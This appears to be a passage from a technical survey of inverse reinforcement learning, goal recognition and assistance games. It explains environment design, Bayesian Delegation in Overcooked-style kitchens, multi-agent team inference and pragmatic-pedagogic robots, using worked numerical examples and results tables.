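*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a follow-up with a single expert, compared environments chosen by the learner with random ones. The learner chose the environment in which it expected its current reward estimate to perform worst. In a maze with three goals, an expert in a fixed layout only visited the nearest one. By moving the obstacles, the learner located all three goals in three rounds of two demonstrations each, while three random layouts were not enough to locate them all.

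They also tested the idea on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows how well policies trained on the inferred rewards performed in new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
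| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Variety explains all of the gain for Hopper and HalfCheetah, while choosing the environments helped in the maze and with Swimmer.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule that picks the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. They proved that, after a warm-up phase, the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many dynamics are available. In dynamics outside the available set, some error can remain regardless of the amount of data, because the available dynamics may not reveal every part of the reward.

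With 100 random mazes to choose from, and without the warm-up that the proof requires, the rule did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. With the warm-up, the method caught up after about 60. The rule often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. A noisy expert that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward, though the earlier study had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative.

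A learner who is also a player gives up some of its own reward to run such experiments. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, where a leader and a follower have separate costs. The leader can choose the action with the most *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the follower's responses change with the unknown costs. With a noisy red in the hall, this would mean opening door A about one turn in eight, a rate at which red is nearly indifferent if b is 0.6. A second version weighs this information against the leader's own cost. In simulations with quadratic costs, it reached the leader's best strategy faster than a method that did not explore.

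### Moving to get a better view

An observer who can't change what an agent does may still be able to choose what to observe, which is the idea behind *active goal recognition*. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) illustrates this with an observer who can place one motion detector to find out which of two goals an agent is heading for. A detector on a square that lies on the way to both goals will probably go off, but this doesn't help tell the goals apart. A detector on the route to only one goal is informative even if it doesn't go off, because that is evidence for the other goal.

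The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the actor's position and goal. At each step, it predicts where the actor would move under each goal, then updates the probabilities according to what it sees or fails to see. It uses a tree search with 100 simulations per move to choose actions that increase the sum of the squared goal probabilities over time. This sum is the probability it can expect to assign to the true goal. With two goals, the sum is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.82 when one has probability 0.9.

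The researchers tested the method on 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it. The actor followed hidden preferences about which squares to cross, so its path could look inefficient. The actor started 3 squares from the observer in the easy condition, 5 in the normal one, and 7 or 10 in the hard one, depending on the grid. The table shows the percentage of the 50 tasks per condition in which the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end, in the order easy, normal, hard.

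| Observer | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24, 12, 18 | 28, 16, 12 |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | 66, 46, 34 | 54, 24, 16 |
| Heads for the actor's most likely position | 82, 76, 68 | 80, 70, 60 |
| Tree search | 82, 70, 66 | 86, 60, 30 |

The first two observers ignored moments when they could not see the actor. When the researchers applied both update methods to the same observations, the method that also used these moments did better in every condition.

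Zhang and colleagues describe the tree search as comparable to the simpler rule of heading for the actor's most likely position, but in the hardest condition the search succeeded half as often. On the large grid it searched only about four steps ahead, too few to find the benefit of reaching an actor ten squares away. The simpler rule moves toward the actor by design, though it would need redesigning for a task where getting closer doesn't improve the view.

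The actor in these tests behaves as if nobody were watching, so the observer's moves affect only what the observer sees. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) also let the observer change the environment while the actor is on its way. The observer can then make the actor choose between routes that would otherwise have looked the same, as blue does by opening one door and locking another.

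## Cooking in Overcooked: inferring which sub-task a partner is doing

Two cooks who have agreed to make a salad both know the pair's goal, unlike the agents in Maze-Maker, where one did not. Each cook still has to infer how the work is divided by working out what the other is doing right now, because if both go to chop the tomato, nobody chops the lettuce.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, studied this problem in small grid kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked. The cooks share one reward and see the whole kitchen, but they cannot talk. A recipe consists of sub-tasks that each bring two things together, such as a tomato and a knife. For a salad, the cooks chop a tomato and a lettuce, combine them on a plate and deliver it. They can combine the tomato, lettuce and plate in three orders, so they have to settle on an order as well as on who does what.

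### Bayesian Delegation

Wang and colleagues' method, Bayesian Delegation, applies Bayesian inverse planning to a list of *allocations*, each of which assigns every cook to a sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations. The cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways, or work together on either one.

The prior favours allocations with quick sub-tasks:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1/V,

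where the sum runs over the sub-tasks in the allocation and V is the estimated cost of finishing each one, roughly the number of turns. An allocation gets a prior of zero if it includes a sub-task that nobody can start yet. Whenever the set of available sub-tasks changes, the cooks discard their beliefs and compute a new prior.

For example, suppose a counter with a gap at one end divides the kitchen. The tomato and the lettuce are on red's side and the knife is on blue's side. A cook working alone needs 8 turns to chop either food, but the two cooks together need 5, because red can put the food on the counter for blue to chop. Each way of splitting the work scores 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. Sharing a sub-task scores 1/5 = 0.2, if a shared sub-task counts once. After rescaling, the priors are 0.28 for each split and 0.22 for each shared sub-task.

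The likelihood of the cooks' moves is the product of their Boltzmann probabilities:

P(actions | s, allocation) = Π exp(−β C(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β C(s, a′)),

where C is the cost of finishing the cook's assigned sub-task after taking that action. (Wang and colleagues write this with a plus sign, but their planner counts costs, so the sign has to be negative.)

Suppose red can step toward the tomato or the lettuce. Blue can step toward the gap to fetch a food alone or toward the counter to receive one from red. A wrong step adds two turns. With β at 1.3, the value Wang and colleagues used, each cook takes the right step with probability 0.931. The table shows the observer's beliefs after red steps toward the tomato.

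| Allocation | Prior | If blue steps toward the counter | If blue steps toward the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tomato, blue lettuce | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Red lettuce, blue tomato | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Both tomato | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Both lettuce | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

For "both tomato" and a step toward the counter, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.222 × 0.931 × 0.931 = 0.193. The four products add up to 0.226, so the posterior probability of "both tomato" is 0.193/0.226 = 0.85. An observer can infer which food red is after from red's step, but needs blue's step to tell whether they are working together.

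Each cook then acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, each cook predicts its partner's moves with a model in which everyone but the partner stands still, and plans its own best route around those moves. If they share a sub-task, each cook plans as if a central controller moved them both, as in the matching game, and carries out its own part of the plan.

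The cooks in the example start out considering the two ways of splitting the work equally likely. Red may act on one and blue on the other, so that both set out to chop the tomato. But after red steps toward the tomato and blue toward the gap, both cooks give probability 0.88 to the allocation in which red has the tomato, and blue switches to the lettuce. Their beliefs nearly match because each cook infers its own role, as well as its partner's, from the actions both can see, and ignores what it had privately planned. Randomness in their planners can still cause small differences.

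The prior is a rough guide to efficiency. An allocation whose two sub-tasks take 1 and 20 turns scores 1.05, while one whose sub-tasks take 4 turns each scores 0.5, although the second finishes much sooner.

### Self-play and unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three recipes in three kitchens, running each combination 20 times for up to 100 turns. They compared it with four simpler kinds of cook:

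- *Uniform priors* updates its beliefs in the same way but starts with all allocations equally likely.
- *Fixed beliefs* uses the same prior but never updates it in response to what its partner does.
- *Divide and conquer* rules out sharing a sub-task.
- *Greedy* does whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores its partner.

The first three columns of results are for teams of identical cooks. The last column is for pairs in which the partner used one of the other four methods.

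| Method | Turns, two cooks | Sub-tasks finished, two cooks | Turns, three cooks | Turns, different partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two identical cooks, most of the benefit of Bayesian Delegation came from its prior. Cooks with fixed beliefs, who never learned from each other, needed about two more turns than cooks using Bayesian Delegation, while those who learned but started from a uniform prior needed 15 more. Learning mattered more with three cooks, where it saved about seven turns. It also helped with the salad when neither cook could reach everything, because cooks with fixed beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each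 waiting for the other to put something down.

The results with unfamiliar partners are less impressive than they look. Bayesian Delegation beat uniform priors by 0.6 turns, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each average. One cook with a good prior seems to be enough, since a uniform-prior cook took 49.8 turns with another uniform-prior cook but 36.6 with a Bayesian Delegation partner. All the partners also used the same list of sub-tasks and the same planner, so they were much more similar to each other than a person would be to any of them.

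Even with a familiar partner, a cook that shares a sub-task still cannot tell when its own part is over. After passing the lettuce across the counter, it should move on, but it keeps treating the chopping as its job until its partner has finished.

### Which kitchens make intentions clear

The three kitchens have the same equipment and differ only in their counters. In *Open-Divider*, the cooks can walk freely between the two sides. All five methods did about equally well in this kitchen with the simplest recipe, one chopped tomato on a plate, so misjudging a partner did little harm.

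*Full-Divider* confines each cook to one half of the kitchen. This removes some ambiguity, because a cook who cannot reach the knife cannot be chopping alone. But it also forces the cooks to pass things across the counter, and food left there may be meant for the partner or just put down. A salad can also be assembled in three ways, which adds to the uncertainty. *Partial-Divider* has a narrow passage, so a cook can either carry food through it or pass it across the counter. In one salad run there, both cooks were at first unsure who would chop the lettuce. Without communicating, they came to agree on that and later on plating the tomato before adding the lettuce.

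Wang and colleagues studied how people interpret such scenes by showing six of them to participants recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 45 who had understood the instructions. The participants watched two cooks for a few turns at a time and rated how likely each allocation was, making 51 judgements each. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated more closely with the average ratings than those of the other four methods, though it had some advantage because its β had been fitted to these same ratings.

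Some scenes showed a clear division of labour from the start, but the journal version of *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that did not. The cook on the left moved to put a chopped tomato on the counter, perhaps so that the other cook could plate it, or perhaps to free its own hands to chop the lettuce. The model's initial inferences differed from people's, but after a few more turns plating became the more probable explanation, and the model inferred the right allocation. In other scenes, the model and people favoured the same allocation, but the model gave it a much higher probability.

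### When the recipe is unknown too

The cooks in these tests always knew what they were making. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026), however, a person chose one of 30 recipes and a robot had to help without being told which. Many recipes start the same way, so the robot can infer little about the dish from the first few actions.

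Their robot tries to bring about a *critical decision point*, a state in which people making different dishes would do different things next. Suppose everything so far fits both a parfait and oatmeal. The robot fetches a spoon, which both need, and leaves the next step specific to one dish to the person. Fetching sugar would point to the parfait, and salt to the oatmeal. The robot searches ahead for actions that suit many recipes and are likely to change its beliefs, so unlike the learner in Maze-Maker, it chooses actions partly for the information they provide.

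Ghose and colleagues report that the robot identified the recipe earlier and more accurately than Bayesian Delegation did. They argue that Bayesian Delegation gives too much weight to action sequences that many recipes share, which spreads its belief across those recipes. But Bayesian Delegation was not designed to infer recipes, since its cooks normally know the recipe. The new method also had a predictor trained on 10,000 valid action sequences for each recipe. In simulation, the person's actions came from the same recipe models as those sequences.

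### Predicting labelled intentions

Bayesian Delegation needs a planner that can work out how much effort every sub-task would take. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) instead trains neural networks to predict intentions directly, in a version of Overcooked where two cooks make onion soup.

The labels come from recorded games. The label for a cook's intention at each moment is the next thing it picks up, puts down or delivers. There are 11 kinds of interaction, such as picking an onion from a pile, and each kind has separate labels for up to four locations, for a total of 44 labels. This method assumes that cooks never change their minds or press the wrong button. If a cook walks toward the onions, finds the way blocked and fetches a plate instead, every step toward the onions gets the label "plate".

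The agent uses its predictions to choose how to play:

1. Ni and colleagues trained ten pairs of cooks with different random bonuses, so that they developed different habits.
2. They grouped the pairs by how well their members played with members of other pairs, compared with their own partners. If two pairs each earn 100 with their own partners and swapped teams earn 60 and 80, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7.
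3. For each group, they trained a specialist policy to play with its members and a network to predict their intentions. They also trained one general network on all the groups.
4. In a new game, the agent uses the specialist whose group network agrees most closely with the general network about the new partner.

Suppose the general network gives an 80 per cent chance that the partner will fetch an onion next, while two group networks give 90 and 20 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.04 and 0.83, so the first group matches this prediction better. The agent adds up such divergences over all 44 labels and all turns so far. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian update, it never directly checks which group network best predicted the partner's actual interactions.

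In six of seven kitchens, the method did at least as well with ten unfamiliar partners as a single policy trained for all partners. When the cooks could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. Its advantage grew with the number of training partners. Removing either the grouping or the selection of specialists lowered the reward.

The case for predicting intentions in particular is weaker. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 labels with 11, 6, or the six basic button presses, average performance was similar, though finer labels did somewhat better. The agent needs only enough information to recognise a style of play. The partners were also all artificial cooks trained the same way as the original ten, so the groups probably suited them better than they would suit people.

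### A partner whose reward is unknown

In the work described so far, all the cooks gain when the soup is delivered, even if they work differently. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents must help unfamiliar teammates without being given the team's reward, so they estimate it from the teammates' behaviour and choose actions to suit it.

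The method replaces the planner with a library of recorded moves by agents whose rewards are known. It estimates how probable a recorded move a in situation o would be under reward R from similar entries in the library:

P(o, a | R) ∝ Σ K(o, a; oⱼ, aⱼ) K′(R, Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R, Rⱼ).

Each sum runs over the library entries j, and K and K′ measure how similar two moves or two rewards are. Suppose moves like the one just seen make up 8 per cent of aggressive agents' records and 3 per cent of cautious agents' records. Seeing one such move then raises the probability that the teammate is aggressive from 0.5 to 0.73.

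Before meeting their teammates, the agents learn a policy that takes the reward's weights as an input. During the game, they feed in the average of the inferred weights, so they need no retraining. Zhang and colleagues prefer the average to the most probable value. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a teammate cares only about doing damage and a 40 per cent chance that it cares only about staying alive, an agent using the most probable value would ignore survival. Averaging the weights gives the average reward if the reward is a weighted sum, but may not for the neural-network rewards that Zhang and colleagues also allow.

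They present a proof that agents using the inferred reward learn an optimal policy. The proof relies on the reward estimate being unbiased, which they take from a result about unlimited data. But that result guarantees only that the inferred rewards will predict the right behaviour, and several different rewards can do that, as in the earlier cases.

The tests used a predator–prey game and the combat game StarCraft, not cooking. In StarCraft, the unknown reward was a trade-off between damage to the enemy and the health of the team. On one map, the agents averaged 2.31 across 11 kinds of teammate, compared with 2.07 for the best agent with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best one trained on a mixture of rewards. They had the highest score with nine of the 11. The inferred weights were close to the true ones. This problem was easier than most in earlier sections because the method was given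 the two reward components and only had to infer their weights.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

A planner may also go wrong because people have habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either the grocery shop to the northeast or work to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who knows this habit infers that they are going to work, while one who assumes only efficient walking thinks the two destinations equally likely.

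GRAIL learns such habits by training a separate policy for each candidate goal on recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It then scores a new trajectory against each policy:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

where T is the number of observed steps and π_g(sₜ) is what the policy for goal g would do in state sₜ. The goal with the highest score wins. No planning is necessary at this stage, so the method is fast.

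Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns each goal's Q-values by reinforcement learning and so models agents as behaving efficiently. They used a 9-by-9 grid and measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect recognition. In a two-goal version of the park example, GRAIL scored 1 when given 20 to 40 per cent of the path, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the results for six goals after 30 per cent of the path. One version of GRAIL uses behavioural cloning, and the other two use the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL.

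| Behaviour | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient, with extra turns | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Behavioural cloning helped most when agents were inefficient in a consistent way. With efficient agents, it did worse than GRAQL, probably because it had only seven recordings per goal. Scoring by squared error also discards some evidence. If one policy gives the observed action a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 0.01 per cent, their squared errors are almost equal, but Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of the first policy by 100.

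All the tests involved one agent. In a kitchen, the recordings would also show how each cook adjusts to its partner. A cook who always leaves the chopping to a fast partner may look uninterested in it, and an observer relying on a policy learned from those recordings would misread the cook when it worked with someone slower.

### Who is working with whom

In the two-cook kitchens, the observer knew that both players were on the same team. With more agents, the observer may not know who is on which team. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents MAGR-BB, a method that infers the teams and their goals together.

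They tested it on four agents who work in two pairs to stack blocks. There are three ways to divide four agents into pairs, and either pair can be the one at the first of two workspaces, which makes six possibilities. Each workspace has seven blocks, and a goal is an ordered stack of two, three or four of them. That gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 goals per team. A complete hypothesis chooses a division into teams and a goal for each team, so their number is

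6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly because each team multiplies it by 1,092, and extra agents also increase the number of ways to divide them into teams. Six agents in three pairs would give 90 divisions and about 117 billion hypotheses.

MAGR-BB scores each team separately to avoid listing all seven million hypotheses. One neural network takes a candidate team and goal as input and estimates the probability of each member's recorded actions. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the team's score, and the team scores add up to the hypothesis's score. This takes 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores.

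The method then skips divisions that cannot contain one of the best hypotheses. Suppose it keeps the ten best hypotheses, and the tenth so far scores −20. If the best goals for the two teams in another division score −15 and −9, no hypothesis with that division can score above −24, so the method can discard all 1,192,464 of the division's goal combinations at once. Scores only fall as more actions come in, so an upper limit computed earlier stays valid, and the method often does not need to update a division's scores.

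By the last step, MAGR-BB had to construct only ten complete hypotheses, and its top choice always matched that of a full search. Total running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because most of the remaining work was updating the team scores.

The method had identified the correct teams and goals by the end of all 20 test runs, which covered four levels of random noise. It found the teams after 1.6 steps on average but the goals only after 6.4 to 7.2, in runs that lasted 7.0 to 8.4 steps. An observer who wanted to help would have learned the goal when the stack was nearly finished. The teams were easy to identify because each had its own blocks. Any hypothesis that put an agent at the wrong workspace made that agent's recorded moves impossible, and the method penalised this heavily.

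A shared kitchen would be a harder test because adding up separate team scores works only if the probability of one team's actions does not depend on the other team's goal. When two teams need the same knife, a cook may step back to let the other team use it. An observer who scores each team separately would see that step as a mistake or a sign of a different goal.

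## Paperclips and staples: demonstrations meant to teach

The cooks in the previous section were trying to make food, and anything their partners inferred was a by-product. A person who knows that a partner is trying to infer the goal may accept a lower reward now to make the goal clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this situation as an assistance game and proves that an efficient demonstration is not always the best one, even for a robot that expects efficient demonstrations.

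### The assistance game

In an assistance game, only one player, called the human, knows the shared reward. The other is called the robot, although in many experiments programs play both roles. The game adds two things to a standard Markov game: a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a prior distribution over the starting state and the parameter. The shared reward is R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the human's action, b is the robot's action and θ is the true parameter.

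The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. On each turn, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning, so the human has a reason to teach only when a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both.

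Cooperative tasks with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. Here the only private information is θ, which never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make paperclips if you prefer them, and staples otherwise". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent task in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden.

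In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states contain everything from the past that matters for future decisions. The robot knows the human's rules and sees the same actions as the coordinator, so it can compute the same probabilities. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

With three possible actions and six possible goals, the coordinator still has 3⁶ = 729 rules to choose from each turn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid searching them all in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the robot has a planned reply to each human action, their method computes the human's best action separately for each goal. In a cooking task with three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory,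 while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

### Making office supplies

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot does best by acting as if θ equaled m, the average of its belief. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 90m, making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), and making 50 of each is worth 50. The robot should therefore make both kinds if m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

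A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51. If the human makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 paperclips are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, they are worth 1 and the robot's 100 items are worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

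In general, two paperclips lead to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, two staples to 92(1 − θ), and one of each to 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is best when neither alternative is worth more than 51:

92θ ≤ 51 and 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, which gives 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92.

This is the range from about 0.446 to 0.554. The robot's replies stay the same even if it knows that the human will act this way, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Teaching changes the human's action for about 11 per cent of possible preferences. It raises the expected total only from 69 to 69.3, but near θ = 0.5 it raises the total by almost 5.

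If the human ignores the robot, making two paperclips shows that θ is above 0.5, but if the human is teaching, it shows that θ is above 0.554. A robot that wrongly expects teaching would rule out θ = 0.51 when that is the true value. Making one paperclip and one staple shows that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human ignores the robot, but only that it is between 0.446 and 0.554 if the human is teaching. These mistakes happen not to affect the robot's choice in this game, but they could in a later task that used the same belief.

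### Demonstrations that cover more ground

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching on a simulated navigation task. For the first half of the game, the human steers the robot around a grid, starting in the middle. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features that depend on how close the square is to known points. The robot infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, the feature-matching method from the rescue case.

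The "expert" human simply maximises reward. The "instructive" human chooses the trajectory τ with the highest

θ·φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature counts, φ_θ is the average counts that the robot would expect if the weights were θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. Suppose that each step on one hill earns 1 and each step on another earns 0.8, and that the robot would expect six steps on the first and four on the second. An expert spends all ten steps on the better hill and earns 10, so the robot learns little about the other. Splitting the steps six and four earns 9.2 but matches the expected counts exactly. The expert's squared mismatch is 4² + 4² = 32, so the instructive human splits the steps if η is above 0.025.

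The researchers tried 500 random sets of weights in each condition. They measured the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights, the error in the inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the inferred and true rewards. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. The F values (F > 962) indicate that the difference was very consistent, but they don't measure its size.

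Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfect behaviour, it thinks many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the human can't show it which one is right.

People also change their demonstrations when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 58 people to cross a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to do the task, while the others knew that another person would watch them and then have to cross a different grid. Those being watched went out of their way to walk on safe colours and often stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times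 on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task, and earned about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from their paths than from the other group's, although it was not designed to account for teaching.

### Pragmatic robots and pedagogic humans

The algorithm in that study was *literal*: it assumed that people act as if nobody were learning from them. A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer, and a *pragmatic* robot takes this into account when it interprets them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, define an equilibrium between the two. If the robot's belief is B, the human's action probabilities and the robot's new belief are

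P(a | s, B, b; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, B, a, b; θ)) and B′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, B, b; θ) B(θ).

This is Bayesian inverse planning, except that the Q-value depends on what the robot believes. The Q-value includes the help the robot will give after seeing the action, so it depends on B′. B′ in turn depends on the action probabilities, which depend on the Q-value. In equilibrium, all three are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find these equilibria by working backwards from the end of the task.

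In their simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot initially thinks the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to infer the recipe. In a similar example from Malik and colleagues' kitchen, the recipes are soup and a sandwich. Someone who wants soup prepares tomatoes, so waiting means a sandwich. The meaning of waiting depends on what the human would have done if they had the other goal.

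The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe when there were four recipes. In the literal column, the human also acts as if alone.

| Human's rationality | Literal | Pragmatic and pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

As in the matching game, there may be several equilibria. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a human can press a red button to ask for a red object or, if both players follow the opposite convention, for a blue one.

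Players who cannot agree on a convention in advance may be able to learn one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study games with many rounds, in which the human's preference can change and the assistant sees the reward after each round. They give efficient algorithms whose long-run reward is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

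### When the robot is wrong about teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a block-building task that shows both the value and the risk of expecting to be taught. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places a third and the robot a fourth. Building a low shape requires placing both new blocks at the side, while building a tall shape requires placing one at the side and one on top, in either order.

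A human who acts as if alone always starts the low shape at the side, but starts the tall shape at the side or on top with equal probability. Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 0.2. When the human places a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the human places a block on top, so the human cannot get the low one.

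A pragmatic robot reasons that a human who wanted the tall shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. The table shows how often each pair builds the right shape.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

The figure is 60 per cent because a human who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will half the time start at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape.

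*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that the four pairings rank in the same order in every cooperative game, with ties possible. From best to worst, they are: a pragmatic robot with a teacher, a literal robot with a teacher, a literal robot with a literal human, and a pragmatic robot with a literal human. This order holds because the pragmatic robot is the best reply to a teacher, a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human, and the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human. A robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching therefore does no better than one that fails to recognize teaching.

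Which robot to build depends on how many people teach. If a share p of people teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds in the block task with probability 0.6 + 0.4p and the literal one with probability 0.8, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then compared the two robots on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was less accurate with people just doing the task than the literal robot was with people teaching. The pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when both were paired with people teaching, but this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the human followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

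The difference must lie in how real people teach. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal robot's. So people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which also reduced the literal robot's accuracy less.

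Giving the robot a model that predicts people better may not help. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, there are two goals and three possible demonstrations, one of which people sometimes give for either goal. Model 1 makes the nine recorded demonstrations four times as probable as model 2 does. But it treats the ambiguous demonstration as equally likely under both goals, while model 2 correctly associates it more with the second goal. Model 2 therefore gives the true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The paper prints a figure for model 2 that would reverse the result, but this is an arithmetical slip.)

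Malik and colleagues also used simulations to test what happens when the human isn't teaching. In a kitchen with four recipes, their pragmatic robot and a teaching human made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the human's choices were noisy. When the human acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent for a rational human and 40 per cent for a noisy one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if it is wrong about their intentions. In the block task, a person who knows how the pragmatic robot will respond can get either shape, which is impossible with the literal robot. But people benefit only if they know how the robot will respond.

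Their proof also requires humans to act on very small differences. It derives the human's teaching from their predictions of how a slightly noisy literal robot will act. If this robot's β is 10 and a correctly completed shape is worth 2, a human who wants the tall shape expects 2 from starting on top and 1.997 from starting at the side. A perfectly rational human always starts on top, but a noisy one would choose almost at random, so a block at the side would be weak evidence about the goal.

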